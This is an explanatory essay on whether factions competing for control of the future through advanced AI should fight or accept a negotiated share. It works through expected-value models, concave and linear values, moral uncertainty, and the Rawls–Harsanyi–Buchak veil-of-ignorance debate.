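# Backing a Fair Compromise or Trying to Win: Veil-of-Ignorance and Expected-Value Arguments

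## The choice between fighting for control and accepting a share

When groups disagree about what the world should be like, one group can try to gain enough power to have its way entirely, or the groups can strike a deal that gives each of them part of what it wants. Wars, elections and lawsuits all involve some version of this choice. Researchers who study the long-term future have taken it up again because of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A capable enough AI might let whoever controls it decide how to use almost all of the future's resources, and the losers might never get another chance to gain control.

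### Two movements and one race

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), the essayist Brian Tomasik imagines two movements racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, a machine with mental abilities as broad as a person's. The winner will be able to enforce its values everywhere. The deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering of the animals in them. The animal welfarists want to cut that suffering drastically, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. Each side has an even chance of winning, so if total victory is worth 100 to each and defeat is worth 0, each can expect 50 from the race.

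Suppose the two sides negotiate instead. The welfarists offer to remove about 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with the ones the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They promise to keep some of everything, and to add robot animals and simulated wildlife that cannot suffer. Tomasik guessed that the ecologists might find this about 60% as good as winning. If the welfarists rate it the same, both sides do better than the 50% they could expect from racing. Tomasik made the numbers up, and the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure of 60%. The example works because the ecologists care much more about variety and big animals than about termites, so they can give up a lot of animals and still keep most of what they value.

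A *faction* is a group, state or company that wants its own values to shape the future. In a *contest*, one faction wins control and the others get little or nothing. A *compromise* is an agreement that guarantees each faction a share of resources or influence. Such guarantees may be hard to get. Tomasik noted that peaceful societies have contracts and legal enforcement, while a faction that already controls everything has no opponent left to make it keep its promises. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more hopeful in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could make contracts that nobody can break.

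The contest is all-or-nothing only if the winner gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one party to impose its will on all others. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the lead required depends on the circumstances, since a technology that could have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that superintelligence would plausibly be enough, if only because its labour would soon make up more than 99% of the economy. A country or company with a temporary lead could also seize energy and materials elsewhere in the solar system, and so outgrow its rivals without attacking them.

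*Against racing to AGI* questions whether winning the race would allow the winner to dominate the losers completely. If it would not, a faction has less to gain from winning and less to lose from defeat, so it has less reason to insure itself against defeat. The choice is between a secure share and a gamble for everything or nothing only if the lead is decisive.

### Expected value, and how value grows with resources

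The 50 that each movement could expect from the race is an *expected value*. To find it, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has an everyday example. There is a 60% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, because you stay dry but have to lug the thing about. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected value is 0.4 × 10, or 4. You should take the umbrella. (Philosophers and economists usually say "expected utility", and the theory that bears the name tells people to choose the act with the most of it.)

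The average is an average of value, and value need not rise in step with resources. Most of the disagreement about compromise starts here.

Values are *concave* when each extra unit of resources adds less value than the one before. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) gives the example that most people would much rather have certain control over one life, their own, than a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's. Both options give control over one life on average, but the first life matters far more to the chooser than the other nine.

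Values are *linear* in a good when each extra unit of it adds as much value as the last. Someone who thinks 2,000 years of bliss is exactly twice as good as 1,000 has linear values in years of bliss, and would be indifferent between 1,000 years for certain and a coin flip between 2,000 years and none.

An agent has *convex* values if each extra unit of resources adds more value than the one before. Tomasik imagined an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. With half of all reachable matter, this agent could build a brain a quarter as valuable as the largest possible one. A 50% chance of getting all the matter has an expected value of half that of the largest possible brain, which is twice as good. Tomasik thought such agents were rare but warranted some caution.

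### 80% of the pie, or an 80% chance of all of it

MacAskill considers a race between the United States and China in which the United States is ahead. The United States could promise to share power and benefits after developing superintelligence and to respect Chinese sovereignty. In return, China might let it proceed alone, since a guaranteed decent outcome could look better to Chinese leaders than the risk of an American victory followed by the end of Communist Party rule. The United States would give something up, but there would be an enormous amount to share, and MacAskill holds that a guaranteed 80% of it is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing.

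The two options contain the same amount of pie on average, so one can be better only because of how value grows with resources. If the whole pie is worth 1, the options compare as follows for four possible factions.

| How the faction values resources | 80% for certain | 80% chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Fully satisfied by the first 1% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Concave (value grows with the square root) | 0.89 | 0.80 |
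| Linear | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Convex (value grows with the square) | 0.64 | 0.80 |

MacAskill's "much" is right for the faction in the top row and fair for the one in the next row. Fighting for control and accepting a share are equally good for the linear faction, and the convex faction should gamble on winning control.

The richer the world is, the smaller the share needed to satisfy ordinary wants. Bostrom and his co-authors calculate that 5% of the world's output could pay everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year if the world were 50 to 75 times richer than in 2017. That would take about six doublings, and they expect advanced AI to speed up growth greatly. A government that mainly wants safety and prosperity for its citizens could then get nearly all of what it wants from a modest share, and would be foolish to risk that share trying to win the rest.

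But great wealth can also work against compromise. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that once people have satisfied the wants that are quickly met, they will spend the rest of their resources on wants that take much more to satisfy or never can be. Some of those wants are altruistic. Others are for more copies of oneself, or for galaxies to own as collector's items. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, mentions a related worry from the book. Human returns to resources diminish today partly because nobody has time for more entertainments, and they might diminish less if resources could buy more time. A faction could then have concave values over a small first share of resources and nearly linear values over the rest. The deal is still better for that faction, but only because it would lose that first share if it were defeated.

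Even a linear faction may have reasons to deal that the comparison leaves out. Tomasik described a race between one faction that wants paperclips and another that wants happy simulated minds. The first needs iron-rich planets and the second needs stars for energy, so both gain by swapping. Tomasik conceded that when two linear factions want the same resources for mutually exclusive uses, a split that matches their odds of winning offers no strict gain. And some values lose most of their worth in any divided future, even with an 80% share.

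### By whose values?

So far each faction has judged the outcome by what it wants now, which is the natural standard for predicting whether it will sign an agreement. But a faction can be wrong to want what it wants, so we can also judge the outcome by the *correct values*. These are the values that ought to determine how good an outcome is, whether they are objective moral truths or what a faction would endorse after full reflection.

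The two standards can lead to opposite choices about the same deal. Suppose the deep ecologists have pulled ahead and now have a 90% chance of winning. One deal on Tomasik's illustrative trade-off curve is worth 84 to the ecologists and 40 to the welfarists. By the ecologists' present values, the contest is better, 90 to 84. But if the welfarists are right about wild animals, the outcome should be scored on the welfarist scale no matter who is in charge, and the deal is better, 40 to 10. An ecologist who gave each view an even chance of being correct would value the deal at 62 and the contest at 50.

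That last sum assumes that 40 on one side's scale means as much as 40 on the other's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, utilities built from one person's preferences have no clear common measure with another's, because no single person's preferences cover both scales. Setting victory at 100 for both sides is a convention that makes the sum possible. The same formula works whether utility measures what a person prefers, as most decision theorists today read it, or which outcome is objectively better, as the philosopher John Broome reads it.

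The meaning of "correct" depends on whether there are moral facts. If there are, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the true view to strike most people as weird and even alien, so every faction now competing may be badly mistaken. If there are none, a faction can still ask what it would want after ideal reflection. Different factions would probably reach different answers, so "correct" has to be relative to the faction asking. Either way, today's opinions are an unreliable guide to the second standard.

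A faction has reason to care about the second standard if its members want to do whatever is best. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish people who want this, and would change course if they learned that something else was better, from people who want particular things and happen to think them best. They suspect that most people belong to the latter group and want more of the things they like, including their own power. A faction made up of such people has no motive to hedge against being wrong, so only the first standard will move it. An outsider who hopes that the future goes well has good reason to use the second standard. When discussing trade between moral views, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the value of the world on the correct view is what ultimately matters, and that anyone unsure which view is correct should also care how much most views gain.

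### Where the question comes from

Tomasik wrote the 2013 essay for people who want to reduce suffering, a small faction with poor odds in any contest. It draws heavily on the ideas of the researcher Carl Shulman, who had pointed out that aversion to risk encourages cooperation. Tomasik also found the central idea in the political scientist James Fearon's work on war, which holds that two well-informed states should always prefer a settlement that roughly reflects each side's chance of winning. Such a settlement need not be fair, and Tomasik accepted that a faction with more power gets more of what it wants.

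Fairness came into the debate through a separate argument. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) recommended collaborating early, while nobody yet knows who will benefit most. In a 2018 paper, Bostrom and his co-authors connected this with the *veil of ignorance*, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose arrangements without knowing which position they will hold. Nobody is sure who will build advanced AI, or where or when. People are therefore partly ignorant of their future positions in reality, and those with concave values should want something like insurance while that uncertainty lasts.

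MacAskill's 2025 essays for Forethought address people who already have views about how the future should go and might conclude that they are the most responsible holders of power. MacAskill argues that from behind a veil of ignorance you would want to enlarge the pie rather than give any one person a larger slice, and that you should often act as if you were behind it, but acknowledges that "these are not knock-down arguments". The campaigns against slavery and for women's votes had to spend decades building influence before they changed anything, and few people now wish they had held back.

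### What kinds of evidence bear on it

An argument can show which conclusions follow from which assumptions. In the table above, for example, anyone who accepts that a faction's values are linear must also accept the tie. But this kind of argument can't show how many real factions have linear values. Formal models have the same limit, though they give exact thresholds and sometimes reveal unexpected effects. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, commented that the simple race model in Bostrom's book is probably too simple to fit reality well, and that its main value is in probing assumptions and prompting richer models. That seems the right way to read most models of AI races.

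Experiments and surveys can help test the assumptions about people. Experiments can show how volunteers choose without knowing their own position, or how much they spend fighting over a prize, and surveys can ask what people would give up for a secure share. But the stakes are tiny or imaginary, and the results can't establish how people should choose or which values are correct. Expected utility theory, for example, predicts many real choices incorrectly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, but philosophers still defend it as an account of how to choose well.

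Historical conflicts had real stakes, and they can show when rivals settled and whether the settlements lasted. Britain and France became allies in the early 1900s after centuries of war, and Egypt and Israel became partners in the late 1970s after several wars. But the historical record may be skewed. Tomasik wondered why animals fight when they could split the prize, and suggested that perhaps they often do split it and people notice only the fights. The same could be true of states. The record also has no case in which the winner took permanent control of everything. Defeated states have usually had a later chance to recover, but a faction that lost to a rival with a decisive strategic advantage would not.

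## Expected value: when a share beats a chance of everything

Two factions are about to compete for lasting control of the future. A member of one faction wants the outcome to be good by the correct values, whichever side holds them, and must decide whether the faction should fight or agree to a split. The small model below illustrates what the decision depends on. The model is original to this report, though published work bears on most of its parts.

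### Setting up the comparison

Suppose that exactly one of the two factions has the correct values. The comparison needs four quantities:

- *q* is the chance that the member's own faction is right.
- *p* is the chance that it wins the contest.
- *d* is the fraction of value that the contest destroys, for example through war damage. History is the best guide to its size.
- *v(s)* is the fraction of all achievable value that comes about when the correct view controls a share *s* of resources. With no resources it achieves 0, and with everything it achieves 1.

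Suppose also that a wrong winner creates nothing of value, and that being right doesn't make a faction any more likely to win. The contest then turns out well in only two cases. Either the member's faction is right and wins, which has probability pq, or the rival is right and wins, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Whoever wins inherits a future that the fighting has damaged, so:

Value of the contest = (1 − d) × [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

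A compromise gives the member's faction a share s and the rival the rest. If the member's faction is right, the correct view controls s. If the rival is right, it controls 1 − s. So:

Value of the compromise = q × v(s) + (1 − q) × v(1 − s)

Both formulas treat confidence in a moral view like an ordinary probability, such as the chance of rain. Philosophers call this approach *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, where "choiceworthiness" means how good an option is according to a given moral view. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) calls it the most influential proposal for how to act when you are unsure which moral view is correct.

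### Forgetting that a share can be wasted too

A tempting shortcut is to multiply a faction's chance of winning by its chance of being right, and compare the result with the share on offer. If a faction has an 80% chance of winning and a 50% chance of being right, this gives the contest a value of 0.4, so half of all resources looks like a better deal.

But half of all resources is also worth nothing if the faction has the wrong values. Its own share is worth q × v(s), so the shortcut should have compared pq with q × v(s). The q cancels, leaving p against v(s). If values are linear, that is 0.8 against 0.5, and fighting looks better. If you count only what your own side would do, doubt about your own values can't be a reason to prefer a share of resources to a chance at all of them, because it discounts both by the same factor.

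Doubt matters because the rival might be right. If the contest destroys nothing, the gain from compromise is:

q × [v(s) − p] + (1 − q) × [v(1 − s) − (1 − p)]

The first bracket is the gain or loss if the member's faction is right, and the second is the gain or loss if the rival is. For the faction in the example, an even split with linear values loses 0.3 in the first case and gains 0.3 in the second. The two cases are equally likely, so the result is a tie, although the shortcut favoured the deal. If value grows with the square root of resources, the faction loses only 0.09 when it is right and gains 0.51 when the rival is. The deal is then better by 0.21 on average, and all of that gain comes from funding the rival when the rival is right.

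### How sure a faction has to be

An even split gives the correct view half of the resources no matter who holds it, so the compromise is worth v(1/2) for any q. This is 0.71 for square-root values, 0.5 for linear values and 0.25 for values that grow with the square of resources.

Even if a faction were certain to win and lost nothing by competing, the contest would be worth only q, so it would beat an even split only if q were greater than v(1/2). The faction would have to be more than 71% sure that it was right if it had square-root values, more than 50% sure with linear values, and more than 25% sure with quadratic values.

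A faction can pass the last of these thresholds and still do better by surrendering. If a faction with quadratic values is 30% sure that it is right, winning is better than splitting, but surrendering is better still, because the rival has a 70% chance of being right. When values are convex, the best arrangement is for one side to have everything, preferably the side more likely to be right.

A large charitable funder is a real example of something close to certain victory, because it already controls its money and doesn't have to fight anyone for it. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* explains why one such funder divides its grants among several outlooks, including one that gives weight to animals and one that concentrates on global catastrophes. Each outlook has a limited number of excellent projects, so money concentrated on one would soon go to weaker projects. Coefficient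 Giving holds that splitting can do more good when returns diminish strongly relative to its confidence that one outlook is clearly superior. This is the same comparison of q with v(1/2), in words. Coefficient Giving also gives the opposing argument, that an investor who knew which stock would do best would buy only that one, and that a philanthropist can take larger risks because it can't go bankrupt. The funder's returns diminish because good projects run out, which doesn't tell us how value would grow with the number of galaxies.

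Most factions can't be sure of winning. The table shows what the contest is worth at various odds, to compare with an even split, which is worth 0.71, 0.5 or 0.25.

| Chance of winning (p) | Chance of being right (q) | Nothing destroyed | 10% destroyed | 20% destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| any | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
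| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

A faction that is certain of its values but has even odds of winning can expect only 0.5 from the contest. So can a faction that is certain to win but has no idea who is right. The contest becomes attractive only when both probabilities are well above one half. If both are 0.9, fighting beats an even split even for square-root values, 0.82 to 0.71, as long as it destroys less than about 14% of the value. (In a real race, a faction may be able to raise its chance of winning only by taking risks that also raise d.)

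### A share that matches the odds

A faction with a 90% chance of winning is unlikely to agree to an even split. A more natural offer is 90% of the resources. At p = q = 0.9, with square-root values, that deal is worth 0.89, which is more than the contest's 0.82 even if fighting destroys nothing. The contest beat the even split because half the resources is too small a share for such a strong faction.

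The result holds for all strictly concave values. On such values, a share s of resources achieves more than a fraction s of the value, so a share that matches the odds makes both brackets positive. The correct view does better under the deal whichever faction is right, so neither side has to estimate q.

This follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that anyone with concave values prefers getting a gamble's average outcome for certain to taking the gamble. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies it to two parties with square-root values and two equally likely futures. One party has 100 units of resources and the other has 25 in the first future, and their positions are reversed in the second. Without a deal, each has an expected value of 7.5, the average of the square roots of 100 and 25. If they agree to share equally, each gets 62.5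 units and a value of 7.91. The improvement is only about 5% because even the unlucky party would have kept 25 units. If the loser would get nothing and the total is 1 unit, sharing equally raises each party's expected value by 41%, from 0.5 to 0.71.

Moral doubt can increase the gain further. In the choice that MacAskill posed in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, a faction with square-root values that judges by its present values gains 0.09 by taking 80% of the pie instead of an 80% chance of all of it. Suppose its members instead care about whichever values are correct and are 60% sure that theirs are. The deal is then worth 0.72 and the contest 0.56, a gain of 0.16. The gain is larger because a rival with square-root values would achieve 45% as much with its 20% share as with the whole pie, and there is a 40% chance that the rival is right.

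Linear values produce the same tie as before. Tomasik gave the example of one agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. The first has twice as much power and is indifferent between two thirds of all resources and a two-thirds chance of getting everything. Tomasik judged outcomes by what each agent wants, but the tie also holds when they are judged by the correct values, for any q. If v(s) = s and the share equals p, the two formulas differ only by the factor 1 − d. Two linear factions with wholly opposed aims therefore gain from a deal only what the fighting would have destroyed.

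Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists do better, with each side getting a certain 60 instead of an expected 50. In the model's terms, v(1/2) is about 0.6. A smooth curve that Tomasik used to illustrate the trade-off gives about 62 for each side when they do equally well. Even if the ecologists were certain to win and would lose nothing in the contest, this deal would be expected to do better by the correct values unless the ecologists were more than 60% sure that they were right about wild animals. The extra 10 points come from choosing carefully which animals to remove. If the two sides had each taken a random half of the land, they might have done no better than 50.

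### When neither side is right, or the stakes differ

Assuming that exactly one faction is right may overstate each faction's chance of being right. If neither is right, the contest and the compromise are both worth nothing. Allowing for that possibility reduces both expected values by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same.

But letting more people share power then becomes an attractive third option. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models a future in which one powerholder in 10,000 is a "bodhisattva", someone strongly motivated to pursue the correct values. Another one in 10,000 is a "rival", who wants just as many resources for something incompatible. The rest are "easygoers", who would be satisfied with the Milky Way and nearby galaxies and would leave the rest of the universe to others. A single ruler has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a bodhisattva. Choosing two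 powerholders at random nearly doubles the chance that one is a bodhisattva, and the other would almost certainly be an easygoer who lets the bodhisattva have nearly everything. With 10,000 powerholders, the expected value is about 43% of the maximum. It then levels off at 50%, after which extra powerholders make the outcome more predictable but no better on average. This is the linear tie again, because bodhisattvas and rivals both have linear values and divide the distant galaxies in proportion to their numbers.

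Forethought calls the result very sensitive to guesses about how common such people are, and estimates that bodhisattvas could be anywhere from one person in four to one in a million. But the result depends mostly on the easygoers, because if most powerholders wanted distant galaxies for themselves, a lone bodhisattva would get only a small fraction of them.

The formulas also count complete success as 1 whichever side is right, but one view might imply that far more is at stake than the other does. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes Ava, who thinks there is a 10% chance that the best world is the one with the greatest total wellbeing, and that if so, resources can do 100 times as much good. If Ava's faction held this view and its rival held the other, the faction's view would get a weight of 0.1 × 100, or 10, and the rival's a weight of 0.9. The decision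 would be the same as if q were 0.92. Even with square-root values, Ava would prefer certain victory to an even split, despite being 90% sure that the faction was wrong. Maximising expected choiceworthiness can let a view with very high stakes dominate the decision, which is the problem named in the title of *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*.

Coefficient Giving avoids the problem by denying that there is a common scale. Its outlooks differ on what kind of thing matters, and it divides money according to how credible it finds each one overall. It grants that this position is controversial and will not maximise impact by any single standard. If there is no common scale, adding up value across moral views is meaningless, and so are the break-even values of q. The case for the deal that matches the odds still holds, because that deal improves on the contest whichever of the two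 views is correct, so nobody has to weigh one view's gains against the other's losses.

### When the two sides' values overlap

A wrong winner might still create much of what matters. Suppose values are linear, p and q are both 0.9, and the winner achieves 80% of the possible value even when it is wrong. The contest is then worth 0.96 and an even split is worth 0.90. Because it matters less who wins, the contest becomes the worse choice once fighting destroys about 7% of its value. If a wrong winner achieved nothing of value, fighting would have to destroy 39%.

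A compromise can sometimes produce a *hybrid good*, a use of resources that does well by two sets of values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to build a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. If that society achieved 90% of the possible value on each view, the deal would be worth 0.9 whoever was right. Even a certain, costless victory would be better only for a faction that was more than 90% sure of its values. When value is linear in resources, a 50% share is worth the same as a 50% chance of everything, but a hybrid good can make the compromise better. For example, Tomasik imagined staples with room for paperclips inside, which would let an agent that wants staples make paperclips as well without giving up any staples.

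The possibility of such trades is also why *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* recommends that anyone unsure about morality should probably prefer a morally diverse future to betting everything on one set of values. If values were linear, moral uncertainty alone wouldn't support that advice.

It is hard to say how common hybrid goods would be. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that one would often exist for two linear views, since each view's best use of resources is likely to be very specific. Similar views can even be harder to reconcile than very different ones. Their example is Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but have different gods. No act counts as worshipping both gods, and each of them could probably make a better trade with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

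A wrong winner could also create a future worse than nothing. Suppose that future would be as bad as the correct view's best future is good, and that half the resources would do half the damage. With square-root values and p and q at 0.9, the expected value of the contest falls from 0.82 to 0.64. The value of an even split falls further, from 0.71 to 0.21, because the wrong side is certain to control half the resources. A deal that also banned what each side found most terrible would restore the split's value to 0.71, more than the contest's 0.64. When values conflict this badly, limits on how each side may use its share can matter more than the size of the share.

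Threats make such limits harder to agree on. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals and could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her resources. If bad outcomes weigh much more heavily than good ones, carrying out threats could destroy most of the value of a shared future, even if it used only a small fraction of resources.

### When the deal might not hold

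The formula for compromise assumes that both sides keep their word. The harm from a broken promise depends on what happens next. If the two sides return to the contest they would have fought anyway, they have lost nothing by trying, so any deal better than the contest is worth attempting even if it will probably collapse.

Betrayal is more serious if one side uses the truce to get ahead. Suppose a faction has a 90% chance of winning and a 90% chance of being right, the value of a share is its square root, and fighting would destroy 20% of the value. An even split is worth 0.71 if it holds, and the contest is worth 0.66. But if the rival breaks the deal and takes everything, the outcome is worth only 0.1, the chance that the rival is right. The split is therefore better only if it is at least 92% likely to hold. A faction that gives each side an even chance of being right has much less to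 lose from betrayal, because it values the rival's victory at 0.5, as much as the contest would be worth if fighting destroyed nothing.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* focuses on the same danger in a deal between the United States and China. A power that becomes confident it can seize almost everything has a strong reason to defect, and sanctions or a damaged reputation will not deter it. The two powers could try to grow at the same pace, so that no single breach would be decisive and each could retaliate against small ones. They could also put AI systems in charge of retaliation, or jointly build an AI-controlled military force whose only purpose was to enforce the agreement. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination of these would work, and adds that an attractive enough deal can be worth making even if it might fall apart. But growing at the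 same pace works only if each side can see what the other is doing, and the technologies that would let one side break away might be easy to build up in secret.

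## What factions would choose behind a veil of ignorance

The calculations so far assume a faction that knows its values and has some idea of its chances. The results depend on how strong and how confident the faction is, so they can't show which arrangement would be fair to everybody. A veil of ignorance removes that source of bias. Behind it, the factions must agree on either a contest or a compromise before any of them knows which values it will hold.

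Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both used this kind of thought experiment to judge societies, and disagreed about how a sensible person would choose. Neither was writing about rivals for permanent control of the future, but their rules are easy to apply to that case.

### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi set out the idea in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953) and *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) explains that in both papers he ranked societies using a then-new theory of how individuals should gamble.

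A wealthy capitalist who would be a minor official under socialism will naturally prefer capitalism, but Harsanyi (1975) argues in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* that this is only a personal preference. To make a moral judgement, the capitalist has to choose as if they had an equal chance of ending up in each person's place. If the society has n members with utilities u₁ to uₙ, the expected utility of this prospect is (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n, the average utility. Someone who maximises expected utility will therefore choose the society with the highest average.

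Suppose there are two factions, and the chooser has an equal chance of belonging to either. A fair lottery that gives the winner total control is worth 0.5 to the chooser, who has an even chance of getting everything. An even split is worth 0.71 if values are square-root, 0.5 if they are linear, and 0.25 if they are quadratic. So Harsanyi's chooser prefers the split when values are concave and the lottery when they are convex, and is indifferent when they are linear.

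A chooser who is equally likely to belong to either faction has a 50% chance of being on the winning side, even if the lottery favors one faction. The expected value of any contest is therefore 0.5 minus whatever the fighting destroys. Not knowing which values you will hold affects this calculation in the same way as thinking each side is equally likely to be right.

With more factions, concave values favour an equal split over a lottery more strongly. If there are ten, an equal share is worth 0.32 to a faction with square-root values, and a lottery ticket is worth 0.1. With linear values, the two are worth the same for any number of factions.

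### Rawls's case for the safest option

In Rawls's version, people choose the basic principles of their society without knowing their class, their talents or what they want from life. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls compares their choice with *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. They would choose a society as if an enemy were going to assign them their place in it.

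Rawls thinks maximin is a poor rule for most decisions, but that it makes sense when people have no good basis for estimating probabilities, when they care little about gaining more than the minimum they can guarantee themselves, and when the other options might turn out to be intolerable. The veil of ignorance creates the first condition. In 1971 Rawls allowed people behind it only the vaguest knowledge of likelihoods, and in the revised edition he allowed them none.

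Rawls also argues from what he calls the strains of commitment. The agreement is permanent, so people shouldn't accept terms they couldn't bring themselves to honour if things went badly. Someone who gambled away their freedom for a chance at greater wealth would always remember that they could have kept it. Factions bargaining over the whole future would be in a similar position, because a faction that lost to a rival with a decisive strategic advantage would have no second chance.

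Rawls's argument about religion is the closest to the factions' case. Behind the veil, people know that they may have religious or moral convictions, but not what these are or how many others share them. Rawls thinks they would insist on equal liberty of conscience and refuse to let the dominant doctrine suppress the rest, even if each of them would probably end up in the majority. Anyone who took that gamble, he argues, wouldn't be taking their convictions seriously.

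This is persuasive when a conviction is mainly a duty to live in a certain way. If your religion requires you to pray, other people's prayers don't make up for losing your own freedom to pray. But some convictions are goals for the world. Someone who thinks each extra happy life matters as much as the last can take happiness seriously and still accept an even chance of filling every galaxy with happy lives instead of the certainty of filling half of them. If their values were convex, taking them seriously would mean gambling. Rawls's argument supports giving each faction enough room to live by its own values, which may take far less than an equal share of everything.

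Maximin favours the split in all three cases, because the loser of the lottery gets nothing and even 0.25 is better than that. But Rawls's conditions for using maximin hold in only some of these cases. A faction nearly satisfied by its guaranteed share has little reason to risk it, but a linear faction still cares a great deal about getting more than the minimum, and a convex faction cares even more.

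### Harsanyi's attack on maximin

Harsanyi's 1975 paper describes someone in New York who is offered a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of flying, death in a crash, is worse than a bad job, so maximin requires staying, however unlikely a crash is. In another example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients. With the drug, one would recover fully, while the other, who has terminal cancer, would live a few months longer. By Rawls's standard, the drug should go to the cancer patient, who is worse off.

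Harsanyi argues that people can't avoid relying on probabilities by refusing to estimate them. People who follow maximin act as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so, and they have to live with the results even if they never consciously made that estimate.

Rawls (1974) replied in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that the maximin rule for choosing under uncertainty is very different from the standard of fairness that judges a society by its worst-off members. He offered reasons for the standard that didn't rely on the rule. He also said that maximin was meant for large questions, not for how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi answered that the medical examples work just as well on a large scale, since a country must decide which of several hundred thousand patients get scarce care. Few choices are larger than how to divide the future, so Rawls's restriction wouldn't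 exempt the factions' choice from maximin.

Rawls's other defence of maximin helps less here. He accepted that maximin becomes irrational if the worst-off gain a penny and everyone else loses a fortune, but argued that such trade-offs don't arise in a just society, where the gains of the better-off tend to raise the position of the worst-off too. When two factions have opposed aims, one side's gains don't tend to help the other. Suppose value grows with the twentieth power of resources, so that half the resources are worth about a millionth as much as all of them. Maximin still requires an equal split, so each side gives up a 50% chance of total success for almost nothing. Harsanyi's objection seems right for values like these.

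### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a position between the two. It allows people to care more about what happens if things go badly, without ignoring what happens if they go well.

One of Buchak's examples is a choice between a steady job worth 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of being worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so by Harsanyi's rule it is very slightly better.

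Buchak divides the gamble into steps. The worker is sure of getting at least 1, and has an 80% chance of getting 3 more, a 30% chance of another 2, and a 1% chance of a final 1. To calculate expected utility, we multiply each step by its probability, p, but Buchak multiplies it by a weight, r(p), which depends on the person's attitude to risk. For a cautious person with r(p) = p², the weights are 1, 0.64, 0.09 and 0.0001. The start-up is then worth only 3.10, and the worker should keep the steady job.

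The lottery for control offers a single possible gain, from nothing to everything, with probability 0.5. With r(p) = p², the lottery is worth 0.5², or 0.25. Caution doesn't change the value of the even split, because the chooser gets the same share whichever faction they turn out to belong to.

| How value grows with resources | Even split | Lottery by expected utility | Lottery with r(p) = p² | Lottery by maximin |
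|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave (square root) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Convex (square) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The cautious chooser prefers the split even when values are linear, and would need more than a 71% chance of everything to give up a guaranteed half. If values are quadratic, the two options tie. But some attitudes to risk favour the contest. Buchak also counts people who are drawn to risk, such as those with r(p) = √p, as rational. They value the lottery at 0.71, which beats the split if values are linear and equals it if they are square-root.

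Buchak decides which attitude to risk belongs behind the veil by looking at how we choose for other people. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt a shoulder, and a muscle spasm and a pulled muscle are equally likely. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but slightly ease a pulled muscle. You might risk heat on your own shoulder, but if you don't know how your acquaintance feels about risk, you should use ice. Buchak concludes that we should choose for strangers with the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, and that people behind the veil should do the same.

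That fits the factions well, since choosing without knowing your own values is a lot like choosing for a stranger. But it doesn't specify how cautious to be. Buchak uses p² as an illustration and doesn't claim it is the most cautious reasonable attitude.

Harsanyi would have rejected the extra weight. He held that a few compelling rules of consistency commit everyone to maximising expected utility, and that a person's utilities already reflect how much they would risk for each goal. On that view, a faction doesn't have linear values unless it is indifferent between getting half of everything for certain and having a 50% chance of getting it all. Buchak treats the value of an outcome and the willingness to gamble for it as separate, and sees no special reason why an outcome's weight should equal its probability. If linear factions could compete without destroying anything, the case for compromise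 between them depends on Buchak being right about this.

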